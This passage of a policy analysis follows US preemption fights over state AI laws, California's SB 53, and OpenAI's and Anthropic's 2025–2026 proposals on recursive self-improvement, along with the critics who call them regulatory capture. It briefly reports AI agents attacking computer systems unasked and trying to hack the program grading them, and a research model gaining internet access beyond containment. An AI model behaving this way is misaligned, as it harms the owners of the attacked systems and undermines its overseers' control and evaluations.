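Writing for a16z, Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed that the federal government regulate the market for AI models and that states punish harmful conduct within their borders. They compared AI to computers, since no law dictates how to build a computer but the law does forbid using one to hurt people. The comparison works well for fraud or discrimination, but less well for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because punishment would come after the harm and nobody can recall a model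 that people have already downloaded.

Anthropic's March filing ended by calling for companies to move toward a common standard of disclosure. In July, Anthropic wrote that it shared the administration's concern about a burdensome patchwork of laws and ideally wanted one national standard. But it opposed stopping the states from acting to protect people if the federal government failed to act.

### The ten-year ban

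In the spring of 2025, the House passed a version of Trump's tax bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban was much broader than OpenAI's exchange, and companies would not have had to submit to federal testing or do anything else in return. It was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

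Amodei opposed the ban that June in a New York Times op-ed, Quartz reported. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" and warned that it would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy. His reason was his forecast that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." A forecast of rapid progress can thus be a reason to keep state laws as well as to remove them. Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard.

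Republicans were using a budget procedure that limits what a bill can contain, so the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money. Reason reported that the original Senate version applied to $500 million in new funding. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, argued that later language put the whole $42 billion program at risk for states that enforced AI laws. Her opposition had broad support, including from 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

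Senator Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by agreeing with a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis voted no, according to Inside Privacy. Cruz must therefore have voted to remove the ban too, so the margin overstates how many senators opposed the idea.

By August, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

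### What SB 53 requires

On September 29, 2025, California enacted SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Anthropic had endorsed it three weeks earlier. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the same law. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have caused real delays.

The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. All of them must publish transparency reports, report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a risk framework and summarize their risk assessments. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve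 expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The table summarizes the law's main duties, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and their likely effect on a model's release.

| Duty | Timing | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Review every year; publish major changes within 30 days | Only if the company's own framework calls for a delay |
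| Publish a transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | Before or at the release of a new model | Only if the report isn't ready |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
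| Protect employees who report serious dangers | At all times | No |

A developer doesn't need a license or the state's approval to train or release a model. It can publish the transparency report on the day of release. The system card that developers commonly publish with a new model can serve as the report if it contains the required information. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

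### How much state laws could help China

Lehane was right that American companies would bear more of the burden. SB 53 also covers foreign developers, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States. Some Chinese models also fall below the law's computing threshold. By a standard estimate, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. An American company could also train a model with that much computation without triggering the law.

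But unequal burdens help China only if they slow American companies, and there is little reason to expect SB 53 to do that. A company can write its transparency report while it finishes testing the model, so the report need not delay the release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before the law passed, so much of the work was already under way.

The requirement that a company follow its own framework is the duty most likely to cause delay. If a company has promised not to release a dangerous model until it has certain safeguards, California can now fine it for breaking that promise. The delay could be long, but the company chose the condition and can change it if it publishes and explains the change. Even this duty would slow a company only when it had judged the risk too high itself.

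In July 2025, Anthropic argued that strong safety protections don't slow innovation. It cited its release of Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against helping people build weapons. The example shows that a company can release a leading model with safeguards, but not how long those safeguards took to build.

Many state laws together could cost more than SB 53 alone. If one state required incident reports within 15 days and another within three, a company could satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline, but it would have more trouble with laws that defined risks differently or required different tests. A better example of a burdensome law is Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination, which Governor Jared Polis signed in 2024 even though he thought it "creates a complex compliance regime", PYMNTS reported. But Lehane's proposed protection for frontier model security would not have covered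 a discrimination law like Colorado's.

If a lead in AI compounds, even a month's delay could matter, and a strict law that held up releases could do serious damage. Neither OpenAI nor Google made that argument for preemption in March 2025. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, which is where automated AI research would happen. But developers can keep using those models while they report the risks, so the law wouldn't stop a company from automating its research.

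### The December 2025 executive order

Republicans in Congress tried again to block enforcement of state AI laws in November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, Trump acted without Congress. His executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a race with adversaries "for supremacy" in AI and calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He ordered federal officials to put pressure on the states in several ways:

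- The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would identify "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national reporting standard that overrode conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law against deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

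Trump also told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, most data center matters and state governments' own use of AI.

The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which Trump criticized for building "ideological bias" into AI models. That complaint has little to do with China. The proposed reporting standard could replace the disclosure rules in California's SB 53. Trump did not estimate how much any state law would slow American companies, and the order imposes no new safety duties on them.

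The order did not itself cancel any state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. In March, Lehane had noted that preemption "will require an act of Congress". TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, had argued that the FCC had no authority to preempt state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has challenged every federal preemption move since the order. Still, the threat of lawsuits and lost funding could discourage states from passing new laws even if the administration loses in court.

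### New bills and campaign money

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a preemption law. The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications" (quoted in FGS Global, 2026). States would keep their general police powers and control over zoning. Representative Yvette Clarke, a Democrat, called the plan "Written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", Common Dreams reported.

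The Great American AI Act, drafted that June by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. It also would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Like OpenAI's 2025 proposal, the draft combined preemption with federal scrutiny, but it made the scrutiny mandatory. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

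AI companies and their backers also financed opposing groups in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC supporting candidates who wanted a single federal framework for AI, began in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. A super PAC can raise unlimited money for elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates. Meta planned to spend "tens of millions" through its own group, according to PYMNTS's *Meta to Invest ‘Tens of Millions’ to Combat State-Level AI Bills*, after spending $518,000 that spring lobbying against technology bills in California.

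In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supported candidates who favored AI safeguards and opposed preemption without strong federal rules. OpenAI's position is harder to infer from the donations because Brockman gave his own money, and in 2026 the company began to support some state safety laws and a mandatory federal safety law.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), although AI did not seem to decide many races. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Athena Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks the new Congress could add a federal standard. By early December, Trahan had a different proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Transformer reported in *The strongest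 AI bills yet* (2026) that neither this proposal nor the two other major frontier AI proposals from members of Congress would override stronger state laws.

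## Self-improvement named in policy papers, November 2025 to November 2026

In November 2025, eight months after its submission to the White House, OpenAI published policy recommendations that raised recursive self-improvement (RSI). Over the next year, OpenAI and Anthropic made RSI one of their main arguments for binding rules on frontier developers. By the end of November 2026, both had proposed limits on how fast or how far AI should advance. Both had also asked for tighter chip controls, and OpenAI still wanted federal law to override some state rules.

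### OpenAI's target dates and first recommendations

In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI wanted to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern would need much less independence because someone else would assign its tasks. The announcement showed what OpenAI was trying to build, but it was weak evidence that the company would succeed on time.

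OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) nine days later. It said that systems able to solve the hardest competition problems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher" than 20%. It mentioned recursive self-improvement in a sentence about safety research, which it hoped could inform decisions such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as self-improving systems came closer. OpenAI did not commit to slowing down, and it did not propose a trigger for a slowdown or a body to decide on one.

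OpenAI discussed policy for two possible futures. If AI spread the way earlier technologies had, OpenAI thought ordinary policy tools should work, and it wanted few new rules and no "50-state patchwork" for AI at roughly the current level. If superintelligence arrived faster than society could adapt, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation would do much. It expected to work with the executive branches of several countries on bioterrorism and "the implications of self-improving AI". OpenAI therefore treated self-improvement as a reason for cooperation later, but wanted relief from state laws immediately.

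OpenAI did not mention China in these public recommendations. Ten days earlier, Lehane had stressed competition with China in his letter to the White House but had not mentioned automated AI research.

### OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2, 2026 plan for a federal law, made recursive self-improvement (RSI) a central issue. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in current systems, "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI". By that definition RSI had already begun, since even AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time would qualify. But OpenAI also wrote that RSI could be the most consequential frontier safety issue of the next decade, which makes more sense if RSI means the full self-improvement loop.

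The company proposed several new duties for frontier developers:

- They would assess their models for severe risks, including progress toward RSI, and publish how they track that progress.
- The most capable models would go through testing by CAISI before public release.
- Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.
- Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine each leading developer's progress toward RSI and its internal use of highly capable models.

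This testing would be mandatory, unlike the voluntary exchange Lehane proposed in March 2025. OpenAI now opposed "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms.

But the testing requirement had limits. It would begin only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, and OpenAI gave no date for that. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, so a company could release a model that CAISI considered dangerous if it published the findings and its response. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits might still stop the company.

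Testing before release also does little about RSI, because a company can use a model for AI research long before selling it. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests might not give the government enough information, which is why it proposed the periodic assessments. It wanted CAISI to treat developing ways to measure RSI as urgent. METR had asked the White House for much the same thing in March 2025.

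OpenAI still asked Congress to preempt state laws on frontier risks once a federal law covered the same risks. States would keep their authority over matters such as child safety, electricity and the environment. OpenAI called its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules that Congress then adopts for the whole country. It also asked the government to strengthen export controls, close loopholes in them, and invest in computing, energy and infrastructure.

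OpenAI justified the last group of requests partly on safety grounds, arguing that a country with plenty of computing power could better evaluate and govern frontier AI. But more computing power would also let American developers run more automated research, which would speed up the process that OpenAI wanted the government to monitor. Its passage on computing does not address this tension.

### Anthropic's papers of May and June

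In May, Anthropic had used the same feedback loop to argue for a longer lead over China. That month it also promised to publish more about how AI was speeding up its own work and about the implications of RSI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). It did so in June, when its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published *When AI builds itself*. Unlike OpenAI, the institute defined RSI as only the full loop. It wrote that "we are not there yet" and that RSI was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

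The institute described three possible futures. Progress might stall because of a shortage of chips or energy, or a limit to what current methods can teach a model. AI might automate most development while people still chose the research directions, which the institute thought most likely on current evidence. Or AI might take over the whole process, and the pace would depend on computing power or the discovery of more efficient methods. In that last case, small flaws in a model's values could grow as each model built the next, until people lost control.

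Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead. A real pause would need several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would settle disputes. Each would also have to check on the others, and the institute noted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

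These conditions were so demanding that the promise required almost nothing of Anthropic in June 2026. Still, the paper contains no request for chips, power or relief from regulation, and the institute committed to researching the missing verification methods. The paper doesn't name China, although a pause that left out Chinese developers would fail the institute's test.

On June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific demands in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (date confirmed by Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). He wrote that disclosure rules such as California's SB 53 had been the right approach while the risks were unclear but were no longer enough. He wanted regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: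 cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. If the test showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the release.

This was the largest difference from OpenAI's plan from eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, calls it "a sharply different answer" to the question of what an evaluator can do.

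Amodei also wanted democracies to share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries, and he endorsed two of the chip bills then before Congress. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. That gap is much larger than the eight months CAISI had estimated in May. Three years might be a fair figure if the American lead compounds, but he did not show that it would.

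### September 2026

The debate became more urgent that summer because AI companies reported that their models were speeding up research, and a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading their performance. Amodei named the episode after OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026).

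On September 9, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. He also wanted companies and countries to share standards for when AI development should slow or stop. He proposed that the national rules apply only to the few well-funded laboratories building the most capable systems, and warned against turning them into restrictions on open-weight models.

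Lehane used "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) more strictly than OpenAI had in June, when it counted AI's acceleration of AI development as an early sign of RSI. He wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that OpenAI should not pursue it until it could do so safely. AI agents could already do some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days, but he wrote that this "is not recursive self-improvement". The evidence of acceleration had grown since June, so OpenAI seems to have changed how it uses the term rather than its assessment of AI's progress.

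OpenAI still intended to build automated AI researchers, but under human supervision and for work on safety as well as capability. Lehane wrote in the month OpenAI had set as the target for its research intern, and he did not say whether the company had met that goal.

He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse:

| Bill | Subject |
|---|---|
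| SB 813 | Designating independent organizations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Registration and independence of AI auditors |
| SB 1119 | Protecting children and teenagers who use companion chatbots |
| AB 1864 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Lehane attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could affect little except whether the governor signed them. None of the bills would limit automated AI research.

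Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) describes the post as a reversal, which is accurate relative to March 2025. But the company had already proposed mandatory testing in June, and Lehane referred Congress to the June blueprint for details. He did not mention preemption himself, and he urged states to keep acting until Congress acted. Because the blueprint included preemption, OpenAI had postponed that request rather than dropped it.

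Three days after Lehane's post, Amodei published the first of two essays calling for a slower pace. His first reason was RSI, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems and "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". His second was the swarm of agents, because he worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn more from current models, so an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the risk.

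He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while keeping export controls on China.

Amodei wrote that the second step would need government support because some forms of coordination were legally difficult. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, since regulators could treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as a cartel. Permission to coordinate would be an unusual favor from the government, because the companies would use it to restrict themselves.

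Clark reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing "automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and chief scientists or co-founders of OpenAI and Google.

### OpenAI's pause and its proposal for global standards

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause is better evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for safety than any of its policy papers. But it was an 11-day response to a containment failure, not a planned slowdown of automated research.

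OpenAI published *Building standards for the next phase of AI* the day after the pause began. The first of its three main goals included building an automated AI researcher, working with it on safety and "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop". The paper proposed common measurements of AI capabilities and common rules for reporting incidents, with the United States leading the effort.

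Curi (2026) noted in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the proposal followed talks between the United States and China. Altman then argued for shared standards at the UN Security Council. In July, he had proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Such a forum could spread safety rules by making access to American AI conditional on them. It could also bring American developers customers, which is close to what Lehane had wanted from export policy in 2025.

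### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible federal law with five elements. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay, lists them in more detail:

- Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
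- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A developer that reached a set level of capability without matching gains in safety and security could not continue training or release the model.

In June, Amodei had proposed blocking only releases. Extending the power to block to internal training and use matters a great deal for automated AI research, because a company could otherwise follow every release rule while using its models to build their successors in private.

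The law would require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic experimentally adopted a 14-day wait for itself, during which staff could still use the new model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought this hopelessly short. He supposed that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the capability level he had in mind. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with almost a year and a half for six 90-day waits.

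The real delay would be shorter still, because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model multiplies research speed by *s*, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. If it doubles the speed, a 14-day wait delays the next model by seven days and a 90-day wait by 45. If it makes research only 25% faster, the 14-day wait causes a delay of less than three days. The rule therefore delays development most when self-improvement is strongest, as Amodei presumably intended, but the delay can never be longer than the wait.

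Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's aims match its developer's intentions). Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice because American companies rarely led one another by more than a few months. Investors seem to have been less worried. Parekh reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

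Amodei opposed broad preemption. He wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he did not want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits. He mainly asked for support on chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he backed the three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to put in the defense bill. Amodei still considered a complete halt undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted chip controls to slow China so that American companies could slow down too.

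### Altman and Brockman's limits

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

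They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If the probability rises to one in eight, its perplexity falls to 8. The measure is precise and hard to dispute when everyone uses the same text and method. But it measures danger only indirectly, because a developer can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

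Amodei and OpenAI's leaders agreed that developers should have to demonstrate safety before moving to higher levels of capability, but they differed on enforcement. Amodei wanted a law that let the government or licensed testers stop a company. Altman and Brockman asked frontier laboratories to agree on limits, but Constantin noted that they named no first limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty for violations. Amodei's speed limit would also apply directly to automated research, whereas OpenAI's limits would apply to the capability of the resulting models, however developers built them.

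### The papers compared

The table sets out what each paper added to the companies' earlier positions. The row for Altman and Brockman follows Constantin's account.

| Paper | Claim about self-improvement | New limits accepted | Support requested | Role of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | The field may need to slow down as RSI approaches | Shared safety principles among developers | Few new rules for current AI; no patchwork of state laws | Not mentioned |
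| OpenAI, June 2026 | Early signs already visible | Mandatory tests, audits, measurement of RSI | Preemption, export controls, investment in computing and energy | Not named in the case for export controls |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Not here yet, but could come soon | A pause if others verifiably pause | None | Not mentioned |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Automated research could worsen other risks | Government power to block releases | Tighter chip controls | Adversary to keep from getting chips |
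| Lehane, September 2026 | Full RSI "not happening today", but AI is speeding up research | Mandatory national rules; standards for slowing or stopping | Exemption for smaller developers | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated researcher is a company goal | Common measurements and incident reports | US leadership of global standards | Proposal followed US–China talks |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Starting to happen across the industry | Embedded evaluators; limits on the pace of progress | Legal help with coordination; export controls | Rival, but also a partner in safety talks |
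| Amodei, November 2026 | Full RSI needs a speed limit | Power to block internal training; a waiting period | Three chip bills | Must not build powerful AI first |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | None reported | Limits on capability relative to people | None reported | None reported |

Preemption, chip controls and investment in energy were old requests. The new proposals were mostly restrictions, and they became stricter over the year. Critics suspect that large companies want such rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to meet, but most of these papers would exempt developers far from the frontier.

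### What the White House and Congress did

OpenAI's June blueprint praised a recent executive order on advanced AI, which Amodei described as an incremental move toward a greater government role. In the same month, the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials were concerned about hacking, not self-improvement. Mowshowitz listed the restriction in *AI #173* under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment". The government could thus hold back a model without the testing law that Amodei wanted.

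The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented and Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh. The administration nevertheless moved toward parts of Amodei's plan. During a Chinese state visit in September, it took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It later issued the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei said advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. His essay may have had little to do with the hotline, since Treasury Secretary Bessent had announced plans for a safety protocol with China in May.

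Congress had passed none of the major frontier AI bills by early December, although OpenAI had asked it to act before adjourning. The bills would go further than OpenAI's June blueprint because each would let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is closest to Amodei's plan. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if the new Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher.

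## The argument that the claims were made to win government favor

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put self-improving AI at the center of their policy papers while asking for new rules, and in November Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Many critics suspect that the companies were using the claims to get something. One form of this suspicion, the positioning reading, holds that claims about self-improvement served mainly to win government favor, whether or not the companies believed them.

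### Three versions and four premises

The positioning reading is about the effects of the claims, so it can be true whether or not the person making them is sincere. It would be true of an executive who fears self-improving AI and wins federal loans by talking about it, but false of one who invents the danger and wins nothing.

Critics have different prizes in mind, and they often move between them.

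| Version | Audience | What the claims are supposed to win |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Government | Energy, money, contracts and relief from rules |
| Capture | Government | Rules that burden rivals more than the company asking |
| Investor | Investors and customers | A higher share price and more sales |

The investor version competes with the other two. If the claims served mainly to sell shares, any government favor was a side effect. The support and capture versions both need four premises:

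1. The claims reached people in government who could act on them.
2. The companies' requests served their own interests.
3. The requests leaned on the claims and would have been weaker without them.
4. The claims moved the government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

The companies' self-interest is easy to show. Carvão and colleagues found that industry positions in the 2025 comments varied with business model, size and perceived strategic advantage. But nearly all lobbying serves the lobbyist's client, so self-interest doesn't distinguish a claim about self-improvement from any other argument a company might use.

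The main 2025 filings from OpenAI and Anthropic don't support the third premise, because neither mentions automated AI research. Officials could still have encountered the claim elsewhere, such as in METR's comment or Amodei's essays. The 2026 papers do use the claim to justify requests. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires knowing what the government would have done otherwise.

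### The case for capture

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture, which usually means an industry gaining control of the rules that govern it. In October 2025, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear.

Sacks described a possible mechanism in July 2026, when he was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. American startups such as Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Sacks argued that calling such models tainted by intellectual property theft would discourage companies from building on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on Anthropic's complaints about copying rather than on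 any claim that AI will improve itself.

After Amodei called for a slower pace that September, Sacks told the companies to slow down and ask for nothing in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wanted the threat of lawsuits over harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, summed up the point as a reminder that companies don't need Washington's permission. That is true of a company acting alone, and Anthropic later delayed a training run without asking anyone. But an agreement among competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law, so asking for the government's help with one is weak evidence of a hidden motive.

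Other critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture but want more regulation than Sacks does. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accused AI companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. Most of the companies' 2026 proposals would exempt developers far from the frontier, so the rivals most affected would be other large developers and companies about to join them.

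Stoller (2026) wrote in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it is more dangerous than building it. He accused executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic". But much of the alarm that month came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 9. In a post, Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Stoller reported that the post had more than 110 million views. Executives are unlikely to have arranged for a departing employee to criticize them in this way.

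The most persuasive version of the regulatory capture argument doesn't assume that anyone is lying. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that he asks only for regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage by making competitors adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Suppose the required testing costs $50 million a year and Anthropic already spends $40 million on it. The rule would cost Anthropic another $10 million a year, while a rival that does no testing would pay the full $50 million.

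Karpf also doubts that outside evaluators working inside AI companies would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators paid the same as staff would depend on money from Anthropic's backers. Banks also have supervisors on site, but only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

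This is a strong objection to the arrangement that Anthropic adopted voluntarily in September. It is weaker against the federal law that Amodei proposed in November, which would put Anthropic's main business at risk by letting the government or licensed testers block its training runs. The proposal doesn't rule out regulatory capture, because such a law could still hurt less prepared rivals more than it hurt Anthropic.

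### The case for support

Fewer critics explicitly argue that the claims were made to win government support. Alberto Toscano comes close in *The Superintelligence Racket* (In These Times), which accuses the AI industry of holding the public for ransom as opposition to data centers grows. If officials believe that the first country to automate AI research will dominate the others, a town that rejects a data center, or a bank that won't lend to one, starts to look like a threat to national security. Stoller adds a financial motive, writing that the leading AI companies are probably unprofitable despite having raised hundreds of billions of dollars, and face cheaper Chinese competitors.

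The order of events weakens this version of the argument. OpenAI made its largest requests for power and public money before its papers stressed self-improvement, and most of its new requests after that were for restrictions.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) suggests a less direct benefit. He calls the press's obsession with doomsday a distraction from the fact that American regulators no longer function. A company might gain if people worried about extinction instead of software that denies them health care. Bode accepts that fears about automated hacking are broadly genuine. His argument may fit the news coverage, but it fits the policy papers less well because the companies use them to ask for stronger regulators.

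### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial public offering ever, according to In These Times. The banks that arranged it are collecting $550 million in fees.

In the investor version of this argument, warnings about AI are a kind of advertising. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, paraphrases the idea before rejecting it: if AI is smart enough to kill everyone, it must be smart enough to handle an office's workflow. A claim that AI is beginning to improve itself would be even better advertising, since it implies the product will soon be much more capable.

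The timing fits. Amodei published his first essay on slowing down about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing and his second essay 11 days after it, and the company's shares rose the day the second one appeared. Karpf notes that the company boasted of a $30 trillion potential market, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough about AI to delay going public. That is roughly what the US economy produces in a year, so the market figure makes sense only if AI takes over a large share of the world's work. Investors who expect rapid progress will find that easier to believe.

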